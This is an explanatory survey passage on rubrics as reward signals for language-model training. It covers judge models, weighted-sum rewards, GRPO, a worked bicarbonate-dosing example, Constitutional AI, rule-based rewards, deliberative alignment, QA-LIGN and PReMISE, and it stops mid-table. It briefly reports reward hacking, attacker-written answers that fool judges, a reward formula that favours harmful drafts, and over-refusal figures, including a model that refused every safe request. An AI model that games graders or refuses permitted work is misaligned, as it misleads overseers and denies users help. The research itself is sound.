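# Rubrics as reward and grading signals in language model training: general principles and question-specific criteria

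## What a rubric is and how it trains a language model

A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring an answer. Schools have long graded essays with rubrics, and developers of large language models use them to test models and, more recently, to train them. In training, a model answers a question, another model scores the answer against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places the growth of this practice in late 2024 and 2025. It describes rubrics as a source of "nearly-verifiable" criteria for questions whose answers no program can check, such as requests for medical advice or fiction.

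Some rubrics consist of general statements that apply to every question, such as "the response is concise." Others list what an answer to a particular question should contain. Many current systems combine the two by having a model turn general principles into criteria for each question.

The model being trained is called the policy. A separate model, the judge, reads the question, the policy's answer and the rubric. Each item in the rubric is a criterion with a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, though some systems allow a partial score. An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts into one reward. Often another model, the rubric generator, writes the criteria beforehand. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) formally defines the policy, generator and judge separately. This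 separation is useful in practice because a misleading reward can come from the criteria as easily as from the judge's reading of the answer.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small version of this arrangement. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote the medical rubrics in advance, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The policy generated 16 answers to each question, so if the judge marks every criterion separately, a question with seven criteria takes 112 verdicts before the policy learns from it.

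### The signals that rubrics supplement

Before rubrics, the reward for open-ended questions usually came from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model to minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is its score for the preferred answer, r_l its score for the other one, and σ the logistic function. The gap between two scores is the predicted log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, so an answer two points ahead should win about 88% of comparisons. The method works for any question on which people can choose between two answers. But nobody records the reasons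 for the choice, and the contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a reward model may reward length or formatting instead of quality. Developers who change a standard also have to revise their comparisons or collect new ones.

An automatic check replaces the learned model with a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way on mathematics and code. For mathematics problems, the policy had to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. With only these rewards, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks because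 they had found them open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its training score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. They did use reward models for general questions, which had no such automatic check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

A check of this sort needs a known answer and covers nothing else in the response, so it gives full credit to a correct result that follows from bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, therefore treats rubrics as a complement to automatic checks even where a known answer exists, and cites work in which combining the two did better than either alone. A drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that they depend strongly on the quality of the verifier, in this case a language model reading prose.

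### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Let c_j be 1 if the judge marks criterion j as met and 0 if it does not, and let w_j be the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as a normalised weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

With positive weights, r is the share of the available credit that the answer earned, from 0 to 1. Dividing by the total weight puts a question with twenty criteria on the same scale as one with seven. Some other rules leave the weighing to the judge. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, describe the advantage of several weighted criteria as partial credit, because an answer that is half right earns more than one that gets nothing right.

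A single right-or-wrong check fits the same formula. Set k = 1 and w_1 = 1, and let c_1 be 1 when the policy's answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Each sum then has one term, and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with automatic checks is a special case of reinforcement learning with rubrics. The reward for DeepSeek's first reasoning model gave equal weight to two checks, one on the answer and one on whether the reasoning was between the required tags, which amounts to a two-criterion rubric judged by a program. The equivalence is only arithmetic, since comparing two numbers is far more reliable than deciding whether a paragraph explains something.

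The reward alone does not settle whether an answer should become more or less likely. A reward of 0.6 is good if other answers to the question earn 0.2, and poor if they earn 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), handles this by comparing answers to the same question. The policy generates a group of G answers and each one gets a reward. If r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation, answer i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

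$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The update makes answers above their group's mean, which have a positive advantage, more likely and those below it, which have a negative advantage, less likely. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves that memory. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, the numerator of each advantage is zero and the question has no effect. Implementations use a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026), for example, sets a minimum value for the standard deviation.

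In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Even if a rubric produces seven verdicts, they are combined into one number, so the training update doesn't distinguish the sentences that earned credit from those that lost it.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. If eight of 16 answers pass a right-or-wrong check, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division because it favours questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but objects that a hard question with one successful attempt may be the most valuable one in the batch. With rubrics, dividing the weighted sum by the total weight doesn't affect the advantages in GRPO, because the total weight is the same for every answer to a question and cancels when GRPO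 divides by the standard deviation. It does affect them in variants that don't divide by the standard deviation.

### A worked example

An example in the appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a 50-year-old man with metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the body. He weighs 65 kg and has a blood pH of 7.05, a PCO2 of 15 mmHg, an HCO3 of 5 mEq/L and a base deficit of −40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The dataset supplies a reference answer, one accepted as good, from which criteria can be derived. The calculation in that answer gives 780 mEq (40 × 65 × 0.3), but the answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction could harm the patient.

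The rubric generator turned the question and the reference answer into seven criteria, each with a category. For training with the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues gave each category a fixed weight: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. In the appendix, the pitfall criterion describes a mistake, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, and has a negative weight. But in training, the researchers worded pitfalls positively, so that an answer gains credit by avoiding the mistake.

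The following answer is invented for illustration:

> The patient weighs 65 kg and has a pH of 7.05, a PCO2 of 15 mmHg and an HCO3 of 5 mEq/L. Bicarbonate required = base deficit × body weight × 0.3 = 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first 4 hours.

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 | Met | 1.0 |
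| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 1.0 | Unmet | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | Unmet | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | Unmet | 0 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | Unmet | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 accurately | Important | 0.7 | Met | 0.7 |
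| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Unmet | 0 |
| Total | | 5.3 | | 1.7 |

The reward is 1.7 / 5.3, or about 0.32. A lenient judge might credit the answer for showing the steps to 780 mEq, even though it omits the lower dose, which would raise the reward to 2.4 / 5.3, or 0.45. A strict judge would take 0.7 points off the reference answer because it gives the patient's weight and pH but not his PCO2 and HCO3, so its reward would be 0.87.

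A reward of 0.32 also looks high for an answer that recommends five times the reference dose. The instructions to the rubric generator define an essential criterion as one that a response must meet to be valid, but missing one lowers the weighted sum by only 1.0 out of 5.3, or 19% of the credit.

The answer's effect on the policy depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose three other answers, also hypothetical, earn 0.87, 0.51 and 0.13. The group's mean is then 0.46 and its standard deviation is 0.27, so the 780 mEq answer has an advantage of about −0.5 and the update makes it less likely. If the three others had all earned 0.13, the same answer would have had an advantage of about +1.7, and training would have pushed the policy towards recommending 780 mEq.

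A judge could also grade the same answer on two general criteria: the response is concise, and it contains correct information. Both come from a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria that Gunjal and colleagues applied to every question in a comparison run. The answer is three sentences long, so the judge can mark it as concise without any medical knowledge. Its formula matches the reference answer and its multiplication is right, but the recommended dose is wrong, and the rubric doesn't state the right one. A judge that can supply the right dose marks the correctness criterion as unmet, and the reward is 0.5. A judge that can't may mark it as met because the arithmetic is sound, and the reward is then 1.0. In that case, an answer that recommended 150 mEq could score no higher, so training would not favor it over this one.

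The question-specific rubric made the judge's task much easier, since the judge only had to look for a figure of about 150 mEq. The criterion contains the medical knowledge, so a physician can inspect it, but an error in the reference answer would also pass through the criterion into the reward. A result from Gunjal and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They had judges of several sizes score pairs of medical answers, one of them deliberately made worse, with and without a question-specific rubric. The rubric helped every judge score the better answer higher, and it helped the small judges most. However, the comparison was with no rubric, so it does not show how much a general rubric would have helped.

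### Where criteria come from and how far they apply

The two rubrics in the example differ in where their criteria come from (source) and how many questions the criteria apply to (scope). A principle-based rubric has general criteria that apply unchanged to many questions. A question-specific rubric has criteria written for grading answers to one question. These criteria may come from a reference answer, an expert, sample answers of differing quality, or general principles adapted to the question.

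| Source of the criteria | Scope: many questions | Scope: one question |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Principle-based rubric, such as "the response is concise" | Question-specific rubric that spells out what a principle requires here |
| Reference answer | Rarely applicable, since the answer belongs to one question | Question-specific rubric, such as the bicarbonate criteria |
| Expert judgement | Principle-based rubric, if the expert writes general rules | Question-specific rubric, if the expert writes for one case |
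| Sample answers | General lessons drawn from many comparisons | Differences between better and worse answers to the question |

Shan and Shao express a rubric's scope in probability notation. They write P(R) for criteria fixed before anyone has seen a question, P(R|D) for criteria that depend on a domain D such as medicine, and P(R|x) for criteria that depend on one question x. This scale is helpful, but it doesn't distinguish rubrics by their source, so one written by a physician and one generated on the spot by a language model can both fall under P(R|x).

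A single rubric can also be layered, meaning that it combines general principles with criteria specific to the question. Lambert reprints one for a prompt to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its early criteria are specific to that prompt, such as a requirement for exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods. The last five are labeled "principle" and cover qualities that would suit almost any question, such as clarity and consistent style.

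Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in experiments on these designs. HealthBench tests a model's responses in 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics that physicians wrote for each one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. GPQA-Diamond tests scientific knowledge and reasoning with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

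Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with question-specific rubrics from three sources and tested them on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The policy scored 34.8% with rubrics written by human experts, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without them. The researchers treat the first two results as comparable. Giving the rubric-writing model reference answers raised the policy's score by almost four points.

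The same researchers found that their fixed list of general criteria did worse than question-specific rubrics, and concluded that effective training needs criteria written for each question. But the question-specific rubrics also drew on reference answers, which the fixed list did not, so some of the difference may be due to the reference answers. Separating the two effects would require a further comparison between the fixed list and question-specific rubrics written without reference answers.

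## Rubrics made of general principles

Developers were training language models on written principles by 2022, about two years before rubric rewards became common. To turn a principle such as "avoid harm" into a training signal, developers have to decide what the judge reads, what kind of verdict it gives and how to use that verdict to train the policy.

### One principle and two answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used an early and influential method to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

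A model first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers under randomly drawn principles, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, and that model produced pairs of answers to 182,831 prompts. For each pair, the researchers drew one principle at random and gave a separate feedback model a multiple-choice question containing the principle, the conversation and the two answers. Under one principle, the feedback model had to pick the answer more typical of someone friendly, courteous, wise and ethical.

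The label for each pair came from the probabilities the feedback model assigned to options A and B. If it gave A a probability of 70%, the label was 0.7. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data and used its scores as the reward. This preference model works like InstructGPT's reward model, except that the feedback model supplied the labels for harm.

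The preference model merges comparisons made under 16 principles into one number, so a developer can't tell from a low reward which principle an answer broke. However, Bai and colleagues found that drawing from all 16 principles gave a more robust preference model than using the same principle for every label.

They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it chose. It then assigned nearly all the probability to one option, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. They therefore clamped every label to between 40% and 60%. Score gaps are log-odds, so a 99% label corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 and a 60% label to a gap of about 0.4. The clamped labels still show which answer the feedback model rated higher, but they discard most of its confidence.

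Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback. It also rarely evaded sensitive questions. The test favoured the new method somewhat, because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the people who had earlier labelled the rival assistant's training data had probably favoured evasion. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

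### True-or-false propositions with fitted weights

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) objected that a guideline like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. They started from a detailed policy that sorted requests into categories and gave each category a response type. Under this policy, the model should answer a request for help with a crime with a brief apology and a refusal, and give a more empathetic refusal to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm. It should comply with a request to classify a hateful text, because that request is safe.

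The researchers broke this policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the answer criticises the user's values. A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition, and its probability of "yes" becomes a feature, φ. Other features combine several propositions into classes such as "ideal". Requests that call for a firm refusal have 20 features, and safe requests have 18. The total reward adds the weighted features to the score R_rm of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

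$$R = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \phi_i$$

Gunjal and colleagues chose their category weights by hand. Mu's team fitted theirs to synthetic answers of known quality. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had a model write four answers to order. For a harmful request, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy already ranks the four, so nobody has to label them. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, the fitting procedure minimises

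$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a)$$

This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a good refusal 1.5. The loss is then 1.5, and to bring it to zero, the weighted propositions must raise the refusal's score by 1.5 relative to the harmful answer's. The right weights therefore depend on both the reward model and the policy. Fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. In a separate test, weights set by hand generally led to more refusals of safe requests.

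People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The grader's mean accuracy on the propositions was 44% with the smallest model they tried, which is worse than chance, and 94% with the largest, a model of roughly GPT-4's size.

Researchers on the team then compared three trained models without knowing which was which. They used 353 prompts, 283 of them safe.

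| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers might prefer the human labels. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, an outside classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged 4.8% of the answers from the model trained with rules and 1.2% of those from the model trained with human labels.

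The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model hadn't learned that such refusals were bad. The researchers added the missing examples by hand before running the comparison in the table. Rules avoid this problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one, even if the data has no example of it. But Mu and colleagues expected the method to suit subjective tasks less well, because a good essay is hard to break into propositions.

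### A judge that reads the policy document

Mu's team split up the policy because they had found language models more accurate on one narrow question than on rating an answer against a long document. OpenAI's next method went back to the document, using the company's o-series models, which reason through a problem in writing before they answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports that OpenAI taught these models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about it.

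Astral Codex Ten's essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* summarizes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Developers write a specification and collect prompts in moral grey areas. They show a reasoning model the specification and ask it to think hard about each prompt. According to BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment*, a judge model later scores answers against the specification, and the score becomes the reward.

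The judge can read the specification when it grades, but the policy has to work from memory. The abstract of *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training the model to recall the specifications and reason over them before answering. This training required no human-written answers or examples of reasoning. An answer scores well only if what the policy remembers leads to the same conduct as the text the judge reads. The trained model then doesn't need a long rulebook at the start of every conversation. The paper reported that the model was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, and refused fewer harmless requests.

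The LessWrong post *On Deliberative Alignment* criticises deliberative alignment as a primary strategy for more capable models. It warns that alignment could come to mean not technically breaking rules written in English. The post also objects to having the model judge its own outputs. If the policy and the judge come from the same model family, they may misread a passage in the same way, and the misreading would earn full reward.

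OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public statements of how the companies' models should behave. Either could serve as a rubric, but publication doesn't show how a company grades answers in training. A judge also needs instructions on which passages apply to a request, what scale to use and how to weigh one breach against another. OpenAI's announcement refers to text from "internal policies", so it isn't evidence that the judge is given the public Model Spec. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since GPT-4, but the policy that Mu's team published is a simplified example that they say does not reflect any real one. Anthropic's 2022 paper gives its principles and the format of the comparisons in full, but these come from an early experiment and are not evidence of how the company grades answers against its later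 constitution.

### A fixed questionnaire

In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) kept the principles separate for longer. They began with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and had two language models draft questions to test for each. After light editing, they had 167 questions in 40 groups called dimensions. The questions stayed the same for every prompt throughout training, but the judge could skip irrelevant ones.

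Of the 167 questions, 42 are true-or-false gates that catch serious violations, such as hate speech. The rest ask for a letter grade, which becomes a number: A is 1, B is 0.5, C is 0.1, D is −0.5 and F is −1. If an answer fails any gate in a dimension, that dimension scores −1. Otherwise it takes the lowest of its grades. Averaging the dimensions under each principle gives three scores, s_help, s_honest and s_harmless, which combine into a base reward:

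$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{help}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.4 for harmlessness. Averaging the scores would give a reward of 0.43, but taking the minimum gives −0.4, so the high scores for helpfulness and honesty can't offset the harm. The researchers describe this as a cap that a single safety violation triggers, but that is true only if the violation makes the whole harmlessness score negative. If harmlessness had ten dimensions and an answer failed one but was perfect on the other nine, its harmlessness score would still be 0.8.

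The policy writes a draft, reflects on it and then writes a revision. The judge scores both versions, and the final reward adds a bonus of ten times any improvement. With R_1 for the draft and R_2 for a better revision, the total is

$$R_1 + R_2 + 10(R_2 - R_1) = 11R_2 - 9R_1$$

A worse draft therefore raises the reward. A draft scored −1 and a revision scored 1 receive a reward of 20, whereas two perfect versions receive 2. The researchers noticed that harmful content persisted in the drafts after training and expected longer training to reduce it, but this formula rewards the policy for keeping it there.

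The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training as both the policy and the judge, because models with safety training often refuse to grade harmful text. After 100 updates with QA-LIGN, attacks from six collections of harmful prompts succeeded 18.7% of the time. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, they succeeded 34.9% of the time after 100 updates and 18.4% after 800. On a harder set of attacks, 800 updates of DPO did better than QA-LIGN, with 43.0% of attacks succeeding compared with 51.8% for QA-LIGN. QA-LIGN wrongly refused 0.7% of harmless requests, while the two DPO models refused 4.8% and 6.5%.

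These results can't show how much the questionnaire contributed, since the DPO models did not draft and revise. Counting updates also understates how much computation QA-LIGN needs. Each update uses 16 prompts with five answers each, so asking 167 questions about every answer takes 13,360 judge calls, and judging the second version of each answer adds more. The three separate scores help a developer see why an answer did badly, but the policy learns only from the combined reward.

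### Mining reusable criteria and auditing the judge

In all four methods, people chose the principles first, but criteria can also come from data. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, derives general criteria from pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. Its main idea is that the judge and the rubric should be tested together, because the same judge with a different rubric measures something different.

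For each of 1,000 pairs of answers, a model names between five and 15 qualities on which the two differ. Many of these candidates overlap or fit only one question. The system groups similar candidates, and a model rewrites each group as one criterion. The model may merge two candidates only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. The system then picked about 20 that had support from many pairs and differed from one another. One of these criteria requires the answer to come in the first sentence, without preamble or hedging.

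The audit of the resulting judge covers four properties, which the researchers call axes:

- Structural adequacy: three models vote on whether each criterion tests a single behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, has a clear scope, and is concrete and observable enough to apply.
- Reliability: the audit measures whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts and whether its scores survive a rewording of the criterion.
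- Preference fit: the criteria should apply to the questions at hand and help the judge predict which answer people preferred.
- Adversarial robustness: an attacker model writes answers designed to score well while violating the intent of a criterion. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as exploits.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, and none ranked first on every measure. AgentEval produced four criteria: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. Judges agreed on these more than on any other set, and they were applicable to 82% of questions in one dataset. Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate, at 30%, but its criteria were applicable to only 3% of questions in that dataset. One criterion it mined from expert conversations concerns a font error in one piece of software. The judge uses such a criterion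 on every question, as it would a general principle, even though the content is specific to one question.

When a rubric fits human preferences poorly, the system drops criteria, keeping only those on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. Length, for instance, often distinguishes two answers, but it fails this test because the longer answer is preferred only about half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. The improvement is smaller when measured against the same judges with no rubric.

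| Judge and format | No rubric | Mined rubric | Mined rubric after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, overall verdict | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, overall verdict | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, each criterion first | 70.5% | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, overall verdict | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, each criterion first | 68.7% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The table omits DeepSeek-V3 in the second format, where it often gave no usable verdict without a rubric. In every other setting, the mined rubric lowered the judge's accuracy, and the repaired rubric brought it back to about its level without a rubric, though Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, stayed below that level. The judges evidently already captured much of what people prefer, and a general list added little. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the rubrics, so their effect on training is unknown.

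A different repair deals with exploits. A model is given a criterion and cases that the judge got wrong, and it proposes new wording using a fixed set of seven kinds of edit. One kind restricts a criterion to the questions it suits: "Score 0 if the prompt does not request code." Another limits the score of an answer with a fatal flaw: "Cap at 2 if any verifiably false claim is present." The system accepts new wording only if it lowers the fool rate on held-out cases and keeps the loss of reliability within a set limit. The average fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a small test, human annotators confirmed only 16 of the 22 exploits that the checking model had flagged.

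### Where general criteria break down

The most familiar weakness is vague wording. In an example from Roy's team, a shop's policy allows 30 days to return electronics. A judge that looks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days, because the rubric doesn't require it to compare the reply with the policy. More explicit scoring instructions help. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, written guidelines for scoring the reasoning and the final answer brought a model's grades significantly closer to those of human annotators.

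Concrete wording has its own drawback, since an attacker can also see what to imitate. For example, one mined criterion requires claims to rest on evidence, but an answer with unsupported claims can satisfy a careless judge by using citations and technical vocabulary. Before the repair, the mined rubrics had a fool rate of 46%, compared with 33% for AgentEval's four broad criteria.

Principles can also conflict. The list that PReMISE mined from the HH-RLHF dataset includes a criterion that the response should ask for clarification when the user's intent is ambiguous. Another requires it to resolve the query fully without "requesting further input." If a question is ambiguous, no answer can meet both. If the two criteria have equal weight, an answer that asks and an answer that guesses get the same score from them, so training on these criteria favors neither. The structural audit would not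 catch this, because it checks for contradictions within each criterion, not between criteria. Published specifications have the same problem. Roy's team cite 2025 work in which Jifan Zhang and colleagues found contradictions and ambiguities in carefully written specifications by looking for cases where different models behaved differently.

The training methods handle conflicts between principles differently. In Constitutional AI, two principles may favour opposite answers. The label then depends on which principle is randomly drawn, and the preference model learns something like an average. Rule-based rewards avoid some conflicts by fixing the response type first, so that complying counts in favour of an answer to a safe request and against an answer to a harmful one. QA-LIGN gives harmlessness priority by letting a low harmlessness score override the average. Someone reading the rules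 can see how conflicts are resolved only in the last two methods.

General principles are sometimes irrelevant to the question. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes asking a Llama model whether an answer about cybercrime followed a rule about animal protection. The model's probability of "yes" was not a reliable score in such cases. The researchers instead used the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", because both were low when the rule was irrelevant. Shan and Shao point out that all fixed-principle methods rely on the assumption that the same principles carry over from one input to the next.

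A relevant criterion can still be useless for training if nearly every answer meets it. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and all 16 answers in a group meet three of them. Those three add the same 0.75 to every reward, so they cancel out of the advantages. If all 16 answers also meet the fourth criterion, conciseness, but the judge wrongly marks one as not concise, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9, and the policy's update from the question is due entirely to the judge's mistake.

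### What people can inspect and revise

The main argument for general principles is that people can read them. Bai's team point out that training on human feedback takes tens of thousands of labels, and that nobody can grasp their combined effect even when a company publishes them. Sixteen principles, by contrast, fit on a page or two. This advantage shrinks as the list grows, and few people outside a project would study QA-LIGN's 167 questions carefully. A judge may also apply a sensible criterion badly, so Roy's team audit the judge's scores as well as the text of the criteria.

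A short list is also quicker to change. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. With rules, a developer can correct such a preference by editing a proposition, checking the grader against the labelled examples and refitting the weights. Mu's team also added their rules to a reward model that had learned to favour refusals too much. The policy trained on the combination refused safe requests about 16 percentage points less often, with no new human comparisons. Using rules saves work only on the reward, because the policy still needs retraining after each change.

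These experiments did not test who should write the principles. Bai's team chose theirs in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them. Mu's team assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already agreed on a policy. A list short enough for such a group to debate cannot contain details such as the right dose for a particular patient or the return period of a particular shop. Some developers therefore keep a short set of principles for people to revise and have a model write the detailed criteria for each question.

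## Rubrics written for a single question

A language model can write a rubric from the question alone, but the criteria are then limited to what the model already knows. Most developers also give the model source material, such as a reference answer, the document the question was based on, a few sample answers or web search results. The choice of material largely determines which requirements the rubric can include and which errors it inherits.

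### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

- Expert grounding: the criteria should reflect the facts and reasoning that an expert would consider necessary. In their datasets, a reference answer stands in for the expert.
- Coverage: the criteria should span several aspects of quality, from accuracy to style and safety, and should include common mistakes.
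- Importance: the weights should make factual correctness count for more than secondary matters such as style.
- Self-contained criteria: a judge should be able to apply each criterion on its own, without specialist knowledge or outside sources.

The last requirement affects the wording most. In the instructions to the generator, the sample criterion for a question about stones in the ureter names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan. If the criterion were only "names the best scan", the judge would have to work out which scan that is.

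The generator reads the question and the reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items. Each item has a short title, a weight and a one-sentence description that begins with its category, such as essential or optional. The generator is instructed to write more items for more complex questions, but the average is only 7.5 items, so most rubrics must be at or near the minimum.

The generator also has to predict common mistakes on a particular question. These pitfall criteria make up 13% of the medical rubrics, but they seem to contribute little. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy scored 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal's team suspect that anticipating a model's mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

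The less a reference answer contains, the less expert knowledge reaches the rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The reference answer says only, in one sentence, that ethanol is the better solvent. The generator wrote seven criteria, and only the one on which solvent is better repeats the reference answer. The others come from the question and the generator's own knowledge of chemistry. One requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work, although the word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", so a mistake in the question became part of the reward.

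### A source document

Gunjal's procedure needs questions that already have good answers. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by having a model write the question, answer and rubric together from a document. They sampled about 100 million tokens from three public pretraining datasets. One model discarded unsuitable documents, such as opinion pieces and advertising. Another assigned each remaining document to one of ten domains and listed up to three kinds of intended reader. A medical article might produce one question for a clinician and another for a family caregiver.

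A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the document and wrote everything in a single pass. Simple questions get four to six criteria and complex ones 10 to 15, including some with negative weights. In one medical example, an answer earns 10 points for identifying the herpes virus HSV-1 and 8 for naming environmental triggers, and loses 10 for leaving out the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine.

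The policy never sees the document, so the question has to include any background needed to answer it. A checking model rejected questions that depended on the document or gave away the answer, as well as answers that the document did not support. Further checks covered the criteria's wording, weights and number. Filtering kept 71.6% of the pipeline's output, or 101,847 questions with an average of 10.9 criteria each. That makes about 1.1 million criteria, compared with about 48,000 that physicians wrote for HealthBench. But the checks compare the answer only with the document, so a plausible error in the document that gets past the first filter can end up in both the reference answer and the rubric.

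Li's team used the data to train a 4-billion-parameter model in two ways. The version trained to imitate the reference answers scored 35.8% on HealthBench and 46.4% on IFEval, while the version trained by reinforcement learning with the rubrics scored 41.5% and 54.9%. In a second comparison, the team used reinforcement learning throughout and changed only the reward.

| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
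|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 44.4% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
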